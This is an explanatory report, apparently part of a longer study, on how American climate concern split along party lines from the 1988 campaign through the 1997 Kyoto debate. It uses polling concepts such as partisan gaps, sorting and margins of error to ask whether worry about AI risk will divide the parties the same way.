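# How American climate concern became partisan, and whether worry about AI risk will follow

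## What does it mean for an issue to divide by party?

Climate change is among the issues that most sharply divide Americans by party. Most supporters of the left-leaning Democratic Party say that human activity is warming the planet, but far fewer supporters of the more conservative Republican Party agree. In the late 1980s, leaders of both major parties promised to act on global warming. Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and so far common in both parties. A few terms from political science and polling make it easier to judge whether it will divide Americans as climate change did.

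Few Americans join a party in the way a European might, so pollsters ask people which party they identify with. In 2025, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 27% of adults called themselves Democrats, 27% Republicans and 45% independents. When pressed, most of those independents said they lean to a party. Including these "leaners" brings the Democrats to 47% and the Republicans to 42%. Many pollsters include them because they mostly vote like partisans. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew survey in which 75% of Democratic-leaning voters backed the Democrat for Congress and 2% the Republican. Republican leaners were less decided, with 58% backing the Republican, 5% the Democrat and 28% unsure.

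### The partisan gap, sorting and polarization

The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it, in percentage points. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. The gap is negative when Republicans give the answer more often. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) reports that 12% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the news exaggerated global warming, a gap of −47 points.

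There can be a wide gap between the parties even when majorities of both agree. Most Republicans in the Annenberg survey, for example, wanted more regulation too. The gap can also widen while both parties become more supportive of something. Pew Research Center found that between 1994 and 2017, the share saying that society should accept homosexuality rose from 38% to 54% among Republicans and from 54% to 83% among Democrats, which widened the gap from 16 points to 29.

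Party sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Polarization is a movement of opinion towards opposite extremes. The political scientist Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, separates the two with an imaginary electorate of 300 people:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap in share liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
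| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

Under polarization alone, every moderate has become a liberal or a conservative, but each party is as mixed as before. Under sorting alone, the country's overall opinions are unchanged, but all the liberals are now in one party and all the conservatives in the other. The last column follows from Fiorina's numbers. The partisan gap widens with sorting but does not change with this kind of polarization.

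Political scientists disagree about whether the American public has polarized or only sorted. Fiorina holds that voters have sorted without polarizing. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replies that several prominent scholars, himself included, have found polarization among ordinary voters too. The comparison of climate with AI does not depend on who is right, because a partisan gap is evidence of sorting either way.

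People can sort by changing their opinion to fit their party or their party to fit their opinion. An electorate can also sort without anyone changing either, as older voters whose opinions don't match their party die and better-matched young voters replace them. Fiorina reports that people change their opinion more often than their party, though at least one study of views on abortion found the reverse.

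### Elite cues and issue ownership

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, commentator or organisation that tells followers which position belongs to their side. One example is the 2012 Republican platform, which in effect opposed abortion in all circumstances. People might follow a cue because they have no time to study the question, or because they want to stand by their party (Leeper and Slothuus, 2016). Presumably new information sways people who lack time more easily than those who follow out of loyalty.

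The best-known account of how cues spread is the political scientist John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model. In this model, people receive political messages roughly in proportion to the attention they pay, accept those that fit their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters based on whatever considerations come to mind at the time. If the model is right, attentive partisans should adopt their party's position before inattentive ones do once party leaders start to disagree.

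Fiorina's figures on abortion fit the prediction. In 1980, Democrats and Republicans at every level of political involvement differed by ten points or less on whether abortion should always be a matter of personal choice. By 2012, the gap was about 20 points among weak partisans, 40 among strong ones, and wider still among donors and activists. The delegates who choose presidential candidates had begun to diverge before 1973, when the Supreme Court established a right to abortion, but ordinary voters took nearly two decades to follow.

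Looking back after 20 years, Zaller judged the evidence that leaders influence opinion stronger than ever, though he thought some parts of his broader theory had held up better than others. Supporters may also influence leaders. Dunlap and his co-authors note a continuing debate over how far activists and primary voters, who pick a party's candidates, push politicians towards stronger positions.

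Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Republicans, for instance, have long owned taxes, and Democrats have long owned health care and the environment. Stubager and Slothuus (2013) explain that, on this theory, a party gains by talking about the issues it owns. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan tested three possible sources of ownership and rejected all but one, which is that the owning party prioritizes the issue in laws and spending. He found that voters do not especially like the owning party's policies on the issue, and that conditions do not detectably improve when that party governs.

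Egan limits issue ownership to goals that nearly everyone shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Neither party owns abortion in this sense, because Americans disagree about the goal. The advantage of owning an issue may also have shrunk. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) find that stressing an owned issue now affects only independents, because partisans already think their own party is more competent.

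AI had no clear owner in mid-2026. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle it better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while the Democrats led by 14 points on environmental policy. (Agreeing with a party's policies is not quite ownership, if Egan is right, but it is close enough to show the contrast.)

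### Four things a poll can measure

Pollsters may ask people whether they are concerned about climate change or AI, whether they believe the problem is real, whether they support a remedy, or whether they trust whoever would apply it. News reports tend not to distinguish these questions. Answers to them can divide by party at different times, because a person can easily hold one view without the others. A Republican might accept that the planet is warming but oppose a carbon tax, or want rules for AI but distrust the agency that would write them.

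In the Annenberg survey, Democrats and Republicans differed less in their concern about AI than in their support for regulating it. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years was 41% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans, a gap of 5 points. The same people were 22 points apart on regulation. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because the regulation question asked people to judge what the government had done so far, and the president was a Republican, Donald Trump.

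The size of the partisan gap can vary even among questions about belief. In the 2016 Gallup data that Dunlap and colleagues analysed, the gap was 34 points on whether the effects of global warming had already begun and 41 points on whether humans were the main cause.

Trust is probably the least stable of the four, since it shifts with control of the White House. These shifts matter for any problem whose remedy is a federal law. WIBC's *62% of Americans Say Federal Government Has Too Much Power* reports Gallup figures showing that, in the year Trump returned to office, the share of Democrats who thought the federal government too powerful rose from 25% to 66%, while the share of Republicans fell from 75% to 58%. Republicans had been 50 points more likely than Democrats to hold this view, and twelve months later they were 8 points less likely.

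Trust in companies can also shift. Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in 2024, according to a corporate reputation ranking that The Washington Times (2026) described in May. Two years later, Democrats rated the companies lower and Republicans rated them higher. That ranking alone would suggest that AI had already divided by party, whereas Annenberg's 5-point gap on AI's impact alone would suggest that it had not.

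### Sorting on one issue against the general trend

Until the 1970s both parties were broad coalitions. Congress had conservative Democrats from the South and liberal Republicans from the Northeast, so each party contained both sides of many issues. Over the following decades these members retired, lost their seats or in a few cases switched parties, and more typical partisans replaced them. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* counts more than 160 moderates in the Congress of 1971–72 and about two dozen in 2022. Since 2004 no Democrat in either chamber has had a more conservative voting record than any Republican in the same chamber. Voters changed more slowly and less completely. Gallup found that between 1994 and 2025 the share of Democrats calling themselves liberal rose from 25% to 59%, and the share of Republicans calling themselves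 conservative rose from 58% to 77%.

A growing party gap on a single issue should therefore be compared with the average gap across issues. On ten questions about political values that Pew has repeated since 1994, the average gap rose from 15 points to 36 by 2017, so an issue whose gap grew by about 20 points over those years only kept pace. An older Pew series begins closer to the time when climate became a political issue. Its average gap was 10 points in 1987 and 18 in 2012, according to WDIY's *It's Not Your Imagination Americans Are More Polarized Says Pew*. In a 2019 Pew survey reported by Courthouse News, the gap on climate was 48 points, compared with an average of 39.

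Not every partisan gap widens. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* compares the gaps on 24 issues between 2003 and 2023. The gap on global warming was among those that grew most. The gaps on the death penalty and same-sex marriage stayed about the same, even though opinion on both issues moved. The general trend alone would make partisan sorting on AI likely, but not automatic, and a gap that grew by a few points over several years would not be unusual.

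### How big a change has to be

Pollsters interview samples, so every percentage has a margin of sampling error. A margin of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. The margin is larger for subgroups because they contain fewer people.

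The July 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, is a typical case. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,165 adults, of whom 530 were Democrats and 379 Republicans, leaners included. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 3.7 points for the whole sample, 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The two party groups contain different people, so their errors are close to independent. The margin on the difference between them is then the square root of the summed squares, a rule that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* sets out:

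√(5.4² + 6.0²) = √(29.16 + 36.00) = √65.16 ≈ 8.1 points

In a poll of this size, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. Annenberg's party groups are a little larger, but its 5-point gap on AI's impact could still be due to chance, while its 22-point gap on regulation is very unlikely to be.

Detecting a change is harder still, because both the earlier gap and the later one carry an error of 8.1 points:

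√(65.16 + 65.16) = √130.32 ≈ 11.4 points

Suppose the party gap on an AI question is 4 points in spring and 13 in autumn. That 9-point rise is short of the roughly 11 points needed to distinguish it from noise, even though a headline could truthfully report that the gap had more than tripled.

Averaging four such polls before an event and four after it halves the threshold, to just under 6 points. Interviewing the same people twice also lowers it. Annenberg did this with 1,241 respondents in 2026 and measured a rise of about 12 points in opposition to local data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The margin of error on that rise was about 5 points when Annenberg compared the two waves as separate samples, and about 3.5 when it tracked each person's answers. These calculations don't account for errors caused by the wording of a question.

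### Which worries count as AI risk

Wording is a particular problem with AI because the term covers so much. Here, "AI risk" means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control or causes mass harm, which is the sense that matters for the comparison with climate. Worries about jobs, children, privacy and data centres are separate and are named individually below.

Many polls don't ask about AI risk in this sense. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how they felt about "advances in artificial intelligence", and 47% chose "concerned". Some may have been thinking of a runaway system, and others of their job or electricity bill. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, from medical research to household utility costs, but loss of human control was not among them.

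The partisan gap also varied by worry, from 21 points for harm to the environment to 16 for jobs and 9 for privacy. So the gap on a general question about AI depends on which worry people have in mind when they answer. If Democrats began to associate AI mainly with environmental harm, the general gap could widen without anyone in either party changing their mind about AI risk. Views of AI risk could also divide by party while the gap on the general question barely changed.

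## How bipartisan was American climate concern between 1988 and 1992?

Climate change became a national political issue in the summer of 1988, during a presidential election and a severe drought. On 23 June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. In the greenhouse effect, carbon dioxide and some other gases trap heat in the atmosphere, and burning coal, oil and natural gas adds to those gases. By September both presidential candidates had promised to act.

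### The 1988 campaign

The Republican candidate, Vice President George H. W. Bush, made his promise on 31 August in a park beside Lake Erie in Michigan. He said that people who thought the country was powerless against the greenhouse effect "forget about the 'White House effect'". *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* (Waldman and Hulac, 2018) reports that he also promised to hold a global conference on the environment at the White House in his first year. He said he would invite the Soviet Union and China and put global warming on the agenda, and pledged that "we will act". He also said that environmental problems were "not a liberal or conservative thing", as quoted in Time's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here's What Changed*.

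Earlier that year, Bush had given the subject much less attention. Bush (1988), in *George Bush on the Environment*, the text of a speech in Seattle, mentioned the greenhouse effect by name only once, in a list of international challenges. Even in Michigan, his main subject was acid rain. The Los Angeles Times' same-day report, *Bush Vows to Start Acid Rain Cutback*, described the conference as one proposal among several and did not mention global warming. On acid rain, Bush said that the time for study alone had passed and committed himself to cutting sulphur dioxide by millions of tons by 2000, but he gave no figure or date for carbon dioxide.

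The Democratic candidate, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, took much the same position. In *Mike Dukakis on the Environment*, Dukakis (1988) listed global warming among the problems that needed international solutions and promised to call a summit of world leaders immediately. He set no target for carbon dioxide either, and his energy programme included "clean coal" as well as efficiency and renewables. He did oppose building new nuclear reactors until the country had a safe way to dispose of their waste. Otherwise, a voter comparing the two statements would have struggled to tell which party was more worried about the climate.

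The parties already had different reputations on the environment in general. The League of Conservation Voters, which rates politicians' environmental records, endorsed Dukakis, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Where the Candidates Stand on the Environment*. Environmental groups criticized Bush for chairing President Ronald Reagan's task force on deregulation, which they accused of weakening rules on toxic waste and wetlands. At a Sierra Club debate for the Democratic candidates, one speaker complained that no Republican had accepted an invitation, although environmental protection "used to be a bipartisan issue" (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *Debate 1988, President, Democrats; Sierra Club Democratic Debate*).

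Bush tried to win the issue back. He took a boat around Boston Harbor, called it the dirtiest in America and blamed Dukakis, as the Los Angeles Times' *Campaign Focus Turns to Schools and Pollution* reports. Presumably he thought Republicans and undecided voters also disliked pollution.

### Hearings and bills in Congress

Republicans in Congress took up climate change before Bush did. In June 1986 Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island convened two days of hearings on ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, which made the front page of the Washington Post, according to the Concord Monitor's *30 years ago senate hearings warned climate change* (2016). The following year Congress passed the Global Climate Protection Act, which made the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for developing a national climate policy (Justus and Morrissey, *Global Climate Change*,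 1993).

Senators of both parties introduced bills in the weeks around Hansen's testimony. Democrat Timothy Wirth's *S. 2667* (U.S. Senate, 1988) proposed a national energy policy with lower carbon dioxide emissions as a goal. Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican, wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons by 1999 for all but medical uses, according to a newspaper article that All Our Yesterdays (2025) reproduces. These industrial chemicals trap heat and damage the ozone layer.

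One of the most ambitious early climate bills came from a House Republican. In *Changing Our Ways or Changing the Earth's Climate*, Schneider (1989) described the Global Warming Prevention Act, which she had introduced with 95 colleagues. It aimed to cut American carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2000. The bill would have required new cars to average 45 miles per gallon within a decade, up from 27, given buyers of efficient vehicles up to $2,000 back in tax, and made drivers of inefficient ones pay more for petrol. Schneider expected consumers to save billions of dollars a year, because using less energy was cheaper than producing more. Koenig (2011), in *Gingrich Cosponsored 1989 Climate Change Bill With Pelosi*, notes that the cosponsors included Newt Gingrich, later the Republican speaker of the House, and that the bill never got out of committee.

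Most of these Republicans came from the Northeast. Chafee and Schneider represented Rhode Island, and Stafford represented Vermont. Two others who appear below, Sherwood Boehlert and John Heinz, represented New York and Pennsylvania. Their wing of the party was already shrinking in Congress. Their bills are good evidence that a Republican could champion climate policy in 1989, but weaker evidence about the party as a whole.

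Congress as a whole did much less than these sponsors wanted. Kilgore (1989), in *Muddling Through*, judged its environmental work in 1988 more form than substance. Justus and Morrissey count 73 measures on climate and the atmosphere introduced in 1989–90 and 71 in 1991–92. Those that passed mostly paid for research, reorganised agencies or attached conditions to foreign aid. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required a national inventory of greenhouse gases and let companies report their reductions voluntarily. Republican senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa added a tax credit that helped the young wind industry (C2ES, *Congress Climate History*). None of these laws limited carbon dioxide, although Democrats controlled both chambers throughout.

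The clearest measure of support for a limit comes from the House in 1992. Boehlert and two Democrats, Henry Waxman and Dante Fascell, proposed to hold carbon dioxide at its 1990 level by 2000, in a new bill also called the Global Climate Protection Act. The League of Conservation Voters' *Global Climate Protection Act* (1992) lists 125 members as for the bill and 309 as against, based on who had cosponsored it by 13 April. The number of cosponsors later reached 146, about a third of the House. Members often vote for bills they haven't cosponsored, so support was probably somewhat wider. Even so, in June the Oil & Gas Journal's *Door Still Open for Action on Issue of Global Warming* (1992) predicted that Congress would neither limit nor tax fossil fuels that session.

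### The ozone treaty as a model

People who hoped for a binding climate agreement could point to the recent success of the Montreal Protocol. Governments had adopted the treaty in September 1987 to cut CFCs and so protect the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States had pushed for deep cuts, while the European Community and Japan had tried to weaken them.

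Reagan had to overrule part of his cabinet to support the treaty on CFCs. *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) traces the dispute through declassified memos. A draft from the spring of 1987 would have frozen CFCs at 1986 levels, cut them by 20% two years later and then by another 30%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and trade and budget officials questioned the science and the cost to industry. Secretary of State George Shultz defended the American position, and Reagan sided with him. The Senate approved the treaty in early 1988 with no votes against.

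The treaty seemed to show that a conservative president and a united Senate would accept binding cuts on a timetable before scientists had settled every question. It also offered a two-step procedure. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added numerical limits two years later. Justus and Morrissey saw the same pattern in the climate talks.

Reagan's administration also supported the 1988 creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and the United States chaired the panel's working group on policy responses. A State Department briefing from February 1989, shortly after Bush took office, argued that the country should lead on climate as it had on ozone. It said "we simply cannot wait" because "the costs of inaction will be too high."

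Republican support for the ozone treaty is weak evidence of how the party would have treated a limit on carbon dioxide. According to the same memos, State Department lawyers had warned that, without a treaty, American courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway. American manufacturers would then have faced limits that their foreign competitors escaped. A treaty was therefore safer for business, and in his Seattle speech Bush praised Du Pont and Dow for deciding to withdraw CFCs. Producers and users of fossil fuels had no similar reason to want a climate treaty. As Wampler points out, limits on greenhouse gases would also affect far more industries, from energy to manufacturing and transport.

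### Bush in office

Bush's administration at first sounded like the State Department briefing. In January 1989 his secretary of state, James Baker, told an IPCC meeting that the world could not wait to act until it had resolved every uncertainty. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, then told Baker to stay away from the subject, according to one of the histories quoted in the notes to David Lipsky's book *The Parrot and the Igloo*. Sununu, an engineer by training, distrusted the climate models and suspected that the people campaigning against carbon dioxide really wanted to stop economic growth. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, sided with Baker.

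The dispute became public that spring. In April, 24 senators from both parties, led by Democratic majority leader George Mitchell, urged Bush to start cutting American emissions without waiting for a global agreement. In May, Hansen revealed that the White House budget office had rewritten his testimony to a Senate committee to make his conclusions sound less certain. He had warned the committee's Democratic chairman, Al Gore, who took the story to the New York Times. Heinz, a Republican, defended Hansen to Sununu. Within a week, the White House announced a workshop to prepare for talks on a climate treaty.

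The main question was whether to accept a target for emissions. At a conference in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in November, the United States agreed that industrialised countries should stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions. The White House (1989) statement calls for this "as soon as possible" but gives no year or emissions level. It also counts the phase-out of CFCs, which then made up about a quarter of American greenhouse emissions, as progress on climate. That argument weakened in 1991. Justus and Morrissey report that a United Nations study that year found CFCs might cause little net warming, because the ozone they destroy is itself a greenhouse gas.

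In a speech to the IPCC in Washington on 5 February 1990, Bush promised "aggressive and thoughtful action" but said that climate policies had to be consistent with economic growth and free markets (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*). Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club called the speech "a gross disappointment" that had more to do with economics than with the environment. The Washington Post later reported that Sununu had rewritten an earlier text that Baker, Reilly and the energy secretary had approved. Sununu said that he had only brought it into line with administration policy. He also accused "faceless" environmental bureaucrats of wanting to take away Americans' cars, which was an early signal to Republicans from one of their leaders.

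The conference that Bush had promised in Michigan opened on 17 April, about three months late and with a narrower purpose. Its official subject was scientific and economic research on "global change". Bush (1990), in *Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference on Science*, described two scientists he had seen on television. One thought the planet could warm nine degrees Fahrenheit by the end of the next century, while the other saw no evidence of rapid change. Bush concluded that the world needed more facts and asked Congress to raise the research budget by 60%, to more than $1 billion. He did not use the words "global warming". European delegates complained that the programme favoured research over action, and environmentalists found a list of "debates to avoid" officials had left on a podium.

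Bush did keep his promise on acid rain. In 1990, after more than a decade of stalemate in Congress, he signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required large cuts in sulphur dioxide. So he was willing to impose costs on industry to protect the environment, at least where he had already committed to a numerical target.

### The 1992 climate convention

Formal negotiations on a climate treaty began near Washington in February 1991. Most industrialised countries had pledged to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000, and many wanted the treaty to include such a target, but the United States refused. Justus and Morrissey summarise its reasons as uncertainty about the climate, how well any given measure would work, and the cost to the economy. American negotiators instead backed Japan's proposal that each country write its own plan and submit it for review.

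Hansen has blamed Sununu for misleading Bush about the science. But the American position on targets stayed the same after Sununu resigned in December 1991, following a scandal over his use of government transport. Cost also explains only part of the American position. In April 1992 an administration study suggested that existing programmes might bring emissions close to their 1990 level by 2000, which was the target other countries wanted. Some officials still feared that meeting it would slow growth, but the administration seems to have objected at least as much to being bound by a target as to the cuts themselves.

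The Framework Convention on Climate Change encourages countries to return their emissions to earlier levels but, as the United States wanted, does not oblige them to meet a target by a set date. Bush signed the treaty at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, against the wishes of some in his party. The League of Conservation Voters complained that American negotiators had watered it down. Hansen later called the treaty "exactly the right response" to the science of the 1980s and gave Bush much of the credit.

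The Senate approved the convention on 7 October by a division vote, in which senators stand to be counted and nobody records their names. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so Republicans must have accepted it along with Democrats. A modest number of opponents could have forced a recorded vote, which suggests that there were few of them or that they thought the treaty harmless. It is hard to tell which, because the treaty was voluntary and senators from coal states had little to fear from it.

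By then Bush was campaigning for re-election against Bill Clinton, who had chosen Gore as his running mate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Candidates Compete for Top 'Green' Spot* lists several of Bush's achievements that environmentalists acknowledged, including the clean air law and a faster phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1988 Bush had boasted of his own part in the ozone treaty, but on 29 October, back in Michigan, he called Gore "Ozone Man" and said that the Democrats would leave Americans "up to our neck in owls" and out of work. Logging restrictions to protect the spotted owl had become a symbol of environmental rules that eliminated jobs.

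### What voters thought

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about global warming. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, analysed a 1990 Gallup survey that asked people how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. She found virtually no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans on any of them.

Guber also combined the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated how much party and ideology mattered once she had allowed for age, education, income, race and gender. Each step from Republican to independent to Democrat added 0.37 points of worry, and each step from conservative to moderate to liberal added 0.15. The predicted difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat was therefore:

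(2 × 0.37) + (2 × 0.15) = 1.04 points

Guber gives 1.03, working from unrounded figures. In 2010 the same calculation produced 4.46. The 1990 model as a whole explained only 2% of the variation in people's answers.

The scale may understate disagreement, because half of the respondents scored 15 or more and had little room to differ. Worry about global warming was also fairly mild. On average, Americans placed themselves about midway between worrying "only a little" and "a fair amount", and they worried more about polluted air and water. Many knew little about the subject, and in a 1992 Gallup survey, 22% said they did not understand global warming at all.

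Above all, Gallup had asked about worry, not remedies. Guber cites a 1998 study by the sociologist Stephen Klineberg and colleagues in which liberals and conservatives were similarly worried about the environment but differed more over policy, for example when a question mentioned taxes or government spending. A 1990 poll on a carbon tax might well have found a partisan gap.

Members of Congress were already divided on environmental issues. Guber writes that their recorded votes had "always split along party lines", and cites studies going back to 1974. Those votes were on issues such as pollution and public land, since Congress had barely voted on carbon dioxide. They suggest that a serious proposal to limit carbon dioxide emissions would have divided the parties in Congress even in 1990, when their supporters were equally worried. Under Zaller's model of opinion, voters could not follow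 their leaders' disagreement until they heard about it, and at this stage the loudest argument over climate was inside a Republican administration.

### How much the parties agreed on

Leaders of both parties agreed that global warming deserved attention and that the country should fund research, use energy more efficiently and negotiate with other governments. These commitments cost little and let almost everyone keep burning fossil fuels. A binding limit on carbon dioxide also had bipartisan support, but only from a minority. About a third of the House, the group of 24 senators and part of Bush's cabinet backed it. The League's list doesn't include totals by party, so it's unclear how many of the House supporters were Republicans.

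Jerry Taylor, a former climate sceptic who later led the Niskanen Center think tank, told Waldman and Hulac that the issue "could have gone either way". He thought Republicans could have come to accept climate policy as they did the acid rain programme. The strength of Baker and Reilly's side in 1989 makes this plausible. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist who observed the early negotiations, also thinks Bush could have achieved more if he had led on climate as he did on acid rain. But acid rain came largely from coal-burning power stations, and cutting it did not require the country to use less fossil fuel overall. To limit carbon dioxide, a president would have had to win over many more industries, and probably many more Republicans from states that depended on them.

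The argument over a target soon spread beyond one party. In April 1993 President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and a coalition of coal and oil users promised to fight any attempt to make that target law.

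## When did the parties separate on climate, and who moved first?

Interest groups took sides first, then members of Congress, and ordinary voters last. Fossil fuel companies began organising four years before Clinton announced his target, and environmental groups had leaned towards the Democrats for even longer. The parties in Congress moved sharply apart on environmental votes in the mid-1990s. Their voters still nearly agreed about global warming in 1997, and a clear gap opened only in the following decade.

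### Interest groups choose a party

Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, traces environmental groups' shift toward the Democrats through their endorsements. In 1976 the League of Conservation Voters called the Democrat Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and the Republican Gerald Ford "hopeless", but formally endorsed neither. It endorsed Carter over Reagan in 1980 and has backed every Democratic presidential nominee since. The Sierra Club joined it in backing the Democratic nominee in 1984. By the early 1990s, nearly all environmental groups' campaign donations went to Democrats.

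Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

The energy industry leaned Republican by then, but not heavily. Karol reports that in 1990 oil and gas companies gave 62% of their donations to Republicans, and coal companies 59%. Even this modest lean was significant, because Democrats had controlled the House for decades and many businesses gave to whoever held power. Commercial banks, for comparison, gave 51% to Democrats. Over the next 25 years energy companies moved overwhelmingly to the Republicans, and they did not return to a more even split when Democrats regained Congress in the 2006 elections.

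Conservative think tanks were slower. AI Impacts dates the first sceptical publication by a major one to 1991. For several years they together produced fewer than ten a year, mostly from the Marshall Institute. Most of the others took no public position until 1996 or 1997, when sceptical reports and press releases became common. These usually argued that the evidence for warming was highly uncertain, or that acting on it would damage the economy.

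AI Impacts is unsure whether the think tanks influenced Republicans in Congress or the other way round. The dates suggest that most of the think tanks can't have moved first, because congressional Republicans had already changed course by 1995. The Marshall Institute is a possible exception.

### The energy tax and the 1994 election

In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was not quite a carbon tax, because it exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also emit very little carbon dioxide. Industries lobbied for exemptions of their own, and each concession encouraged others to ask. Clinton eventually settled for a much smaller tax on petrol. Democrats still controlled both chambers of Congress, so Republicans could not have stopped the BTU tax without help from some Democrats.

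In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. AI Impacts reports that members who had supported the energy tax suffered for it at the polls. But the tax was only one of several issues. The gun lobby was campaigning against a ban on assault weapons, and Newt Gingrich had given Republican candidates a shared national message. Gingrich, who had cosponsored Schneider's ambitious climate bill in 1989, became speaker. Under the new majority, Congress held fewer hearings on climate change, and committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists.

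The League of Conservation Voters' scores show how far apart the parties had moved. Each year the League picks a set of environmental votes and scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100, where 100 means always voting the League's way. IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health* gives the party averages for 1970, and Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment* (2021) gives them for 1980. Dykstra's later column, *Meet the Zeroes*, gives them for 1990, a year he picked at random for comparison. The environmental writer Donella Meadows gave the averages for 1995. Later figures come from edie's *Republican voting record on the environment slammed* (2000), Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says* and Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

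| Votes in | Senate Democrats | Senate Republicans | Senate gap | House Democrats | House Republicans | House gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 44 | 29 | 15 | – | – | – |
| 1980 | – | – | – | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| 1990 | 65 | 32 | 33 | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| 1995 | 89 | 11 | 78 | 76 | 15 | 61 |
| 1999–2000 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 77 | 17 | 60 |
| 2016 | – | – | – | 94 | 5 | 89 |
| 2017 | 93 | 1 | 92 | – | – | – |

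The gap in the Senate roughly doubled between 1970 and 1990, then more than doubled again by 1995. The Spokesman-Review reported that the League called its 1995 scorecard the most polarized it had ever issued. Part of the jump probably reflects control of the agenda, since the new Republican leaders decided what came to the floor and the League scored only 12 House votes and 14 Senate votes that year. But the gap was still at least 60 points in both chambers five years later, so 1995 was not an outlier.

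Karol, who averages the scores over each two-year Congress, describes a gradual change, with the influence of party growing continuously from the late 1970s. AI Impacts describes an abrupt change in the early 1990s. The figures above fit a slow separation that sped up.

Republican losses in the Northeast and gains in the South do not fully explain why Congress divided. Karol compared senators from states that had elected one from each party. Paired senators represented the same voters, yet they differed about as much as the parties did in the Senate as a whole, and in a few Congresses they differed more.

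The scores are imperfect evidence about climate because they cover everything from logging to drinking water. The newest edition, the League of Conservation Voters' *National Environmental Scorecard* (2025), also counts votes on voting rights and on President Trump's nominees. The League normally leaves out votes on which everyone agrees, which makes the parties look more divided than they are. In 2025, Democratic leaders averaged 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House, and Republican leaders averaged 2 and 0.

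### The Senate votes 95 to 0

The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and governments planned to agree on them in Kyoto, Japan, in December 1997. That July, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign any treaty that limited the emissions of developed countries but not those of developing ones. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican.

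The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. Vice President Al Gore had flown to Japan on the last day to help save the talks. The Clinton administration signed the agreement but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

Republicans were therefore not alone in turning against climate action in the 1990s. Every Democrat who voted that July rejected in advance the kind of treaty that Clinton's government signed, though some may have meant the resolution as an instruction to the negotiators rather than a refusal. Even so, the public argument that autumn was between the parties. Clinton and Gore campaigned for a treaty, while many prominent Republicans and conservatives questioned whether the planet was warming at all. In *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 analysis for Gallup, the sociologist Riley Dunlap wrote that commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh had begun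 to attack the evidence in the 1990s, particularly in 1997.

### Public opinion before and after Kyoto

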